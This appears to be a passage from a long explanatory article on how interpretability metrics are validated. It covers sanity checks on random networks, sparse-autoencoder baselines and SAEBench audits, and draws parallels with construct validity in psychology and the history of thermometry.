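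Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. The other two did not, and both were written to expose failures of validation methods. In a larger sample of 30 papers, 19 substituted a score for the assumptions under a strict rule, and 26 did under a lenient one.

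The audit has serious weaknesses, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and only one person coded them. Two people coded the 30 papers, but they agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. None of the 30 appeared to have a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely mention such a section, so this finding adds little to the result from the first ten.

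The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the practice is. The logical point doesn't depend on the audit, since a test can't support a claim over its rivals if the rivals would pass too. It is also unclear whether listing assumptions would help much, and Lin and Liu concede that sections listing them could become boilerplate.

A more constructive reply is that researchers can rule out rival explanations by restricting the map or by intervening in more ways. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a different paper about causality in interpretability, compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, if positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones about restaurants, researchers need other examples, such as negative film reviews,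 to separate sentiment from topic.

The experiments with new names and several logic gates support this reply, since both made it harder for a false explanation to pass. Restricting the map is a less certain remedy. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can combine unrelated features to imitate the value a researcher is looking for. In one test, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

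## Testing metrics on networks with nothing learned to find

Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on language models with random weights, where the method should have failed. Without that test, researchers would not have known how little the scores meant. Such a test case is called a null model, a system that researchers know lacks what they are looking for. In interpretability it is usually a network with random weights. If a method gives the same result on a random network as on a trained one, the result is not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

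Suppose a metric gives a score above 0.8 to 90% of networks that have learned concepts. If it gives such a score to only 10% of random networks, then a score above 0.8 multiplies the odds that a network has learned concepts by nine. If it gives such a score to 90% of random networks too, the odds don't change.

### Saliency maps of a random network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient, but discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer and produces a coarser map.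 Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

The researchers took an image classifier, Inception v3, and a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and ending with a completely random network. At each stage they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains what the network learned should change as random numbers replace the learned weights.

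The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. Such networks can memorize their training images but can only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it.

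Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies the average by the pixel values. In its maps, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the signs of the map's values became random almost at once, so pixels that had counted for "bird" now often counted against it. The outline survived because of the multiplication. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient is, so even random gradients produce a speckled picture of the input.

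Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. The output closely resembled some of the maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

### Was the random network a fair comparison?

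Later critics accepted the logic of the test but disputed what a pass or a fail means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too, since that is the right answer. The two maps then match even if the method works well.

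They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from a group that included espressos. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs with a random network but only the espresso with the trained one, so it passed. The evidence is example maps rather than measured similarities, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what the network has learned.

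Randomization tests may also be too easy to pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noise patterns are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, and suggested that random weights make gradients noisier.

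Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel in the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so the pixel should stay unimportant. When the researchers blurred patches of an image and checked how well each map predicted the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than three gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomization test.

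This argument doesn't apply once the early layers are random too, and Guided Backpropagation also failed in that case. But together the critics show that this test is a poor way to rank methods, since a method may fail because of the task or pass only because it is noisy.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues asked the same question about SAEs. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.

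| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Starting values from before training | Starting values from before training |
| Rerandomized, including embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Rerandomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Learned |
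| Control | Learned | New random noise every time a token appears |

Even in a random network, the word "papers" always enters as the same vector, so later activations can still reveal which word it was. The control removes this consistency by giving "papers" a different vector each time.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of text for each version, at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. They then sampled 100 latents per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked.

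In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. The pattern held when the team trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. A researcher could not have told from these scores alone which SAE came from the trained network.

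Fuzzing scores were also insensitive to how good the SAE was. For the one-billion-parameter model, the team trained SAEs with few latents, only four of which could be active at a time. These SAEs explained clearly less variance than the normal ones but got similar fuzzing scores. Scores did fall, especially in later layers, for an SAE trained on just one million tokens, so the metric can at least detect a badly undertrained SAE.

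Bricken and colleagues had earlier made the same comparison on a one-layer model and found that automated interpretability scores did separate the trained network from the random one. Many latents from the random network responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the team could not make sense of them. Heap and colleagues consider their results compatible with this, because the random versions of their smallest models also scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

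In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and tied to particular words. A chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and has no token of its own. The overlap in scores between trained and random networks may therefore be specific to text.

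### What did separate the networks

Heap and colleagues had expected the random networks to yield simpler latents, so they also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its most strongly activating passages, the entropy of the latent is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$.

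In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. One latent from the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 0 was most active on "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons, medical training equipment and sports shoes. Another, from a version with random layers but learned embeddings, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

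Entropy alone would not work as a quality score, because the control had the highest entropy. Its latents responded to many tokens with no describable pattern. Entropy is more informative when combined with the fuzzing score. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse explanations. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. The average fuzzing score obscures these latents because it also includes all the single-token latents, which are easy to explain.

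### Is the score wrong, or right about something else?

A random network scrambles its input, but it doesn't destroy the structure in it. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many concepts, nearly all zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is a sum of the same few concepts with the same strengths, just in new directions, and an SAE may find those directions as easily as the old ones.

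Real layers also have nonlinear steps, for which no such identity exists. Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data and on word embeddings. The networks' outputs still looked sparse, and an SAE could more easily reconstruct word embeddings with few latents after they had passed through a random network. Some of the sparsity that SAEs find may therefore come from the random network itself, but Heap and colleagues leave open how much comes from the network and how much from the text.

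Defenders of the metric can therefore reasonably reply that a latent responding to "trainers" in every sense is a real pattern in the network's activations and is easy to describe and predict, so a high score for it is correct. The automated interpretability score may be a valid measure of how predictable a latent is from text, and random networks have predictable latents.

But people usually want the score to support a stronger claim. A company that reports that its model has an internal concept of deception is claiming that training produced more than a detector for the word "lie". An average score that random networks can match doesn't support that claim. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs do find something more in trained networks than in random ones, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

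### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Researchers can also use a trained language model but stop the SAE from learning. An early version of this test compared SAE features with random directions in the same activations. The Alignment Forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that the learned features got clearly better automated interpretability scores.

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test in which part of the SAE is random and the rest trains normally. They used three baselines:

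- **Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder, which decides when each latent is active, still learns.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. The directions and the thresholds for activity still learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

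According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing here means predicting something about a text, such as whether a review is positive, from the single most informative latent. Editing means swapping latents between, say, "Tokyo" and "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

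These figures come from different baselines. The 0.69 belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 to the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The researchers don't tie the 0.87 to a baseline, but they give a score of 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder in the main text. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
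|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scales also make some of the gaps look smaller than they are. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the Frozen Decoder has 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which is still a large share. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds on the second, so it should score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 therefore shows almost no editing ability.

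The accidental collapse of one SAE supports this reading. On Llama 3 8B, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder ended up with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The researchers trained each SAE three times with different random seeds and tested the differences statistically. The fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing and editing in 41 of 60. With three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

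### How random is a direction with a cosine of 0.8?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produces the most striking results, which Korznikov and colleagues take to show that an SAE can score well without learning meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. So a latent in this SAE will practically never line up with a feature unless it started near that feature.

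A latent can contain a lot of a feature without lining up with it, though. Let $r$ be its random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to $r$, both of length one. The latent's direction is allowed to become

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which also has length one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Nothing restricts the choice of $u$. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Training can therefore point $u$ almost exactly at the feature, and the latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, some thirty times what chance would give.

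Such a latent would not count as having recovered the feature under the 0.8 threshold that the team used on artificial data. But it adds a substantial amount of the feature to the reconstruction whenever it is active, so calling it random is misleading. An angle of 37 degrees is also not a tiny adjustment.

The team also tried stricter limits, which make it possible to check whether this learned component matters. The last row below is a Frozen Decoder with evenly spread random directions, like those from which the Soft-Frozen Decoder starts. (In the table above, the Frozen Decoder's directions imitate the overall spread of Gemma's activations, so they already carry some information about the model.)

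| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance and editing scores fall as the room for learning shrinks, and both drop sharply when there is none. The smaller differences in editing scores could be noise, but the sharp drop suggests that good editing depends on directions that are at least partly learned. Probing scores barely change, so they are of almost no use in judging whether an SAE's directions are meaningful.

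Both decoder baselines can score well on interpretability because the score depends only on when a latent is active, and the encoder that determines this is free to learn. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter test, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still more than one might expect from random weights, but Gemma's activations contain a lot of learned structure, and a random encoder can pick up some of it.

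Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three baselines and look at the gap on each metric separately. This is good advice, and their own results are more informative when read one metric at a time.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random networks expose only part of the problem. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content.

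The researchers had deliberately made a common mistake. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If there are 10,000 and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active even in a dead fish. Scientists can prevent this by demanding stronger evidence for each result when they run more tests.

The paper proposes a similar safeguard for interpretability. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, count how many of the random networks score at least as well, and compute

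$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, a probe told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

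A third test used Pythia-160M to predict where places are on the map from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Because the random versions kept the learned embeddings, this test measures what the later layers add. Testing whether training taught the model any geography at all would require randomizing the embeddings too.

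*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed or the sample, or the researchers left out a statistical correction, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
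- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept from the activations, and claim that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches, including the one that Heap and colleagues found. The paper describes non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks, as the deeper problem because neither remedy resolves it. More data will only confirm that the explanations score equally well. According to the paper, such ties are also why explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on new ones, and why a small change in method can determine which explanation a researcher finds.

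The paper's example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals the input. If either part is disabled, the other still produces the right output. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both therefore all have perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no other simplicity rule can break the tie because the two are interchangeable. Comparing the circuits with random networks wouldn't help either, since all three can produce the behavior.

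Setting each part to 1 separately, with the input at 0, settles the question. When a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both parts. This is easy in a network with two parts and a known design. In a large model, backup parts may matter only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

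## How a metric can be validated without a known right answer

Tests on random networks can expose a bad metric, but a metric that passes them may still measure the wrong property. Researchers can't check this by comparing its scores with the right answers, because nobody has those answers for a language model. Psychologists face the same problem when measuring anxiety and intelligence, and physicists once faced it with temperature.

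### Construct validity

An employer who wants a test that predicts sales can give it to the sales staff and compare the scores with their sales figures. A test of anxiety has no equivalent of the sales figures. A psychiatrist could rate the same people, but the ratings may be no more accurate than the test, and anyone who checks them against a better standard has to ask how accurate that standard is.

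Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called an attribute like anxiety a construct. To justify reading a test score as a measure of a construct, they proposed using a theory, however sketchy, that links the construct to things people can observe. Researchers then check the theory's predictions about how scores should behave.

In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by students who know the person well, and at 0.55 with how much a painful shock disrupts thinking. If the test measured ambition, scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. Together, these results make anxiety the better explanation, although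 no single comparison could have settled the question.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) named the two kinds of evidence in this example. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Discriminant evidence is weak or no correlation with measures of other properties. The paper also put reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between nearly identical methods and validity is agreement between very different ones.

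They used a 1937 study of animals' drives to show why the methods have to differ. On an activity wheel, measures of hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each correlated with itself on a retest. But the wheel's measure of hunger correlated at only 0.48 with a measure of hunger from a box where animals had to cross an obstacle. Much of what the wheel measured was evidently how animals behave in wheels. Two SAE metrics that use the same language model as a judge could similarly agree because of how that model judges.

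Cronbach and Meehl saw three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Any of these could explain why Anthropic's tanh penalty improved the usual metrics but made latents harder to read. The metrics might not track good features. Good features might not always be easy to read, as later work on frequently active latents suggests. Or something else in the training might have caused the problem, which became the team's own best guess. Researchers can't determine which explanation is right from a single conflict between a metric and inspection.

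### How physicists validated thermometers

The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how scientists came to trust thermometers before they had any independent measure of temperature. NYU lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* give readings from three thermometers that all show 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one reads 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, a physicist would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

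In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking how well thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, without first deciding which type was right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of one another even when Regnault varied the density of the air. One object can't have two temperatures at once, so mercury thermometers that disagreed by five degrees could not all be right, though the air thermometers' agreement did not prove that they were right.

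Regnault was testing reliability. Claude Pouillet had already produced convergent evidence in 1837, according to NYU's notes. He measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns heat into an electric current, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this, and an air thermometer also agreed with the thermocouple. These instruments work on different physical principles, so they were unlikely to share an error. Even so, the modern value is about −38.8°C, which is further from their readings than the readings were from one another.

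Chang calls the overall process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast summarizes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct that starting point. Cronbach and Meehl had used the thermometer as an example of the same thing, and the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a rough judgment, such as how hot something feels.
2. Build an instrument that mostly agrees with the judgment but gives more consistent results.
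3. Use the instrument to find regularities, such as the fact that samples of one substance melt at nearly the same reading.
4. Develop a theory that explains the regularities, and use it to correct both the instrument and the original judgment.
5. Repeat with the better instrument.

The first thermometers had to agree with people's sense of heat, or nobody would have had reason to think they measured it. Now that thermometers are established, nobody rejects one just because a room feels warmer than the reading.

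Interpretability researchers can check a metric against their own reading of latents, much as a thermometer can be checked against touch. They have built scores that partly agree with such readings. Fuzzing scores, for example, correlate at 0.69 with people's ratings of explanations. But researchers have few cases like a melting point, where everyone has good reason to expect the same measurement every time.

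### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the lack of a single good metric by combining eight. Two of them are loss recovered and the automated interpretability score. The others are:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a simple classifier recognizes a known concept from only a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept has odd gaps, for example a latent for words starting with S that is inactive on some of them because more specific latents fire instead |
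| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes a model's knowledge of hazardous biology but not its other knowledge |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether switching off the latents for gender fixes a classifier that has learned to use gender to recognize professions |
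| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one profession harms recognition of that profession more than of others |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the other designs on the usual curve of reconstruction against sparsity, but they did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels. Whether they are better SAEs depends on whether those five metrics are valid.

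In May 2026, Chanin audited the parts of SAEBench that are supposed to measure general quality. The audit left out unlearning and feature absorption, and included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. According to Chanin, a good metric should have five properties:

- It gives higher scores to better SAEs when researchers know the true features.
- It rises as an SAE trains.
- It gives the same score when someone runs it again on the same SAE.
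- It separates different SAEs by more than its own random fluctuations.
- It ranks SAEs the same way at different settings that should be interchangeable.

These are the kind of predictions Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, and none of them requires knowing the true features of a language model.

### The smallest difference worth believing

Chanin ran each metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and got these results. For SCR and TPP, "top-10" means the test switches off ten latents.

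| Metric | Relative noise | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP top-10 | 39% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

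Chanin's main results give a range of 0.2% to 23%, but TPP is even noisier at its standard setting of ten latents, where a difference between two SAEs must be larger than the average score to be meaningful.

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The usual 95% threshold multiplies this by 2.78, a value that allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs:

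$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If one SAE scores 0.45 on SCR top-500 and another scores 0.35, the difference of 0.10 exceeds 0.086, so a researcher can be fairly confident that the first SAE really scores higher. But when Chanin tested SCR top-500 on artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. If the same is true of language models, the first SAE is probably the worse one.

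More runs would only make the researcher surer of the wrong choice. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula lowers the threshold to about $2.27s$, or 0.05 for SCR top-500. (Chanin gives $1.6s$, which does not match the formula.)

The threshold also applies only to two particular SAEs, while a researcher usually wants to know whether one design is better than another. The same design can produce a better or worse SAE depending on the random seed used in training, and repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce that noise.

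### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the metrics at 28 points during training. Most scores rose, but TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever the test switched off 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that some SAEs got worse the longer they trained.

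Training can make an SAE worse. It lowers the SAE's loss, which is only a proxy, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had shown that training can move an SAE away from the correct features when its L0 is too low. A score that falls during training is therefore only a warning sign about the metric, and the case against SCR and TPP also rests on other tests they failed.

The harder test was whether the metrics could distinguish similar SAEs, which is what SAE developers usually need. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. The variation in each metric's scores could then come from the variant, the training seed or fluctuations during training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 metrics, counting every setting of a metric separately. Pure noise would exceed 20% less than once in a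 thousand tries.

Four of the seven are basic measures: the share of latents in use and three closely related measures of reconstruction. The others are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and one of RAVEL's scores. So most of the metrics that people introduced because reconstruction error was inadequate are worse than it at separating similar SAEs. Reconstruction error has the advantage of being extremely stable, but that doesn't make it a better guide to features.

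A metric that fails to separate the variants isn't necessarily flawed, because the variants may be equally good. Chanin also points out that nine of the 34 metrics ranked a different variant first on each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected if all 34 had ranked the variants at random.

Chanin then checked whether the metrics ranked SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for four similar ones. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is some convergent evidence when the SAEs differ a lot and almost none when they are similar. Even the +0.44 may partly reflect shared methods, since some pairs are the same metric at two settings.

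Karvonen and colleagues chose their metrics to capture different things, so some disagreement is expected. The disagreement between sparse probing with one latent and with ten is harder to explain this way. Their rankings of the four similar SAEs had a correlation of −0.4, but four SAEs can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a value like that can easily arise by chance.

### Scores against known features

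None of these tests shows whether a score tracks the features themselves. To test that, Chanin used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation vector is a sum of about 34 features on average, and some features are far more common than others. Many of the features belong to hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can only occur together with one like "dog".

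Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and graded each SAE against the true features in two ways. For the direction grade, Chanin paired each latent with a different true feature and averaged how closely their directions matched. The timing grade measures whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is present. Chanin counted a metric as successful if it tracked either grade.

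| Metric | Rank correlation with direction grade | Rank correlation with timing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

TPP at its standard setting has essentially no correlation with the direction grade. When the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, the correlation was +0.42. A valid metric should show no correlation for such features, so this is a failure of discriminant validity.

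A perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its standard setting, where the metric otherwise looks respectable. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE stores an unwanted concept in a single latent, so the other nine latents that the test switches off should have stayed on. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as the test switches off more latents. The correlation was also unstable, ranging from −0.10 to +0.90 on altered versions of the artificial data, although each figure comes from only five SAEs.

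Sparse probing did best on this test, but it can't distinguish a good SAE from an excellent one when both score near the maximum. On single features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, while their direction grades ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### The metric that did best

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable metric overall. It works like ordinary sparse probing but uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the classifiers more carefully. Its scores had very little noise, rose steadily during training and separated the four SAEs better than those of the other newer metrics. Chanin used ordinary sparse probing for the tests on artificial data, so the evidence that sae-probes is valid is indirect.

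In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the directions of a working Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was still active on the same text but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The shuffled SAE was worthless as a description of which directions the network uses, but its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and its automated interpretability score did not change either. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero.

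Sparse probing depends only on when latents are active. Its scores can still correlate with the direction grade among normal SAEs, because training shapes the encoder and the directions together, and an SAE that gets one right tends to get the other right. The correlation disappears when something breaks that link. For example, SAEs with frozen random directions score nearly as well on probing as fully trained ones.

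Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers validate "a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. A high sae-probes score supports the inference that a few latents are enough to recognize concepts people have chosen, but not that the SAE has found the directions the network uses. SCR, which Chanin advises against using, is worse at ranking SAEs but did detect the shuffled directions.

### The circularity of artificial data

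All of this evidence about validity comes from activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso constructed as sparse sums of directions. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out whether a language model's activations have this form, and the circles that represent weekdays suggest that some do not.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. An SAE design that fails when its central assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, while one that succeeds may still fail there. Much the same applies to metrics, so the bad results for TPP and SCR are stronger evidence than the good ones for sparse probing, though a metric could also fail because the artificial task imitates the real one poorly.

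Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their artificial data is realistic because it reproduces patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs match the true features in the artificial data best despite their poor reconstruction, and they also do well on SAEBench. But then the data gets part of its credibility from agreeing with SAEBench, and Chanin later used the data to judge SAEBench.

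Chang's history suggests that such a loop can be useful as long as each side can correct the other, as happened here when Chanin rejected two of SAEBench's metrics. But this loop is weaker than Pouillet's, because air, alcohol and thermocouples work in different ways, whereas SAEs and the artificial data both treat single directions as the basic units. If networks store much of what matters in circles or other shapes, the two could keep agreeing and researchers might never notice those shapes.

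Even when the true features are known, researchers have to decide how to score an SAE's recovery of them. On SynthSAEBench data, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worst of the four designs they tried, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best of five. The teams compared partly different designs and scored them differently. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over every true feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with room for only a quarter of the features and averaged over matched pairs, so an SAE wasn't penalized for features it couldn't fit. Averaging over matched pairs is reasonable if SAEs always have fewer latents than a language model has features, but someone looking for a rare feature would prefer averaging over every true feature.

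### Other sources of known answers

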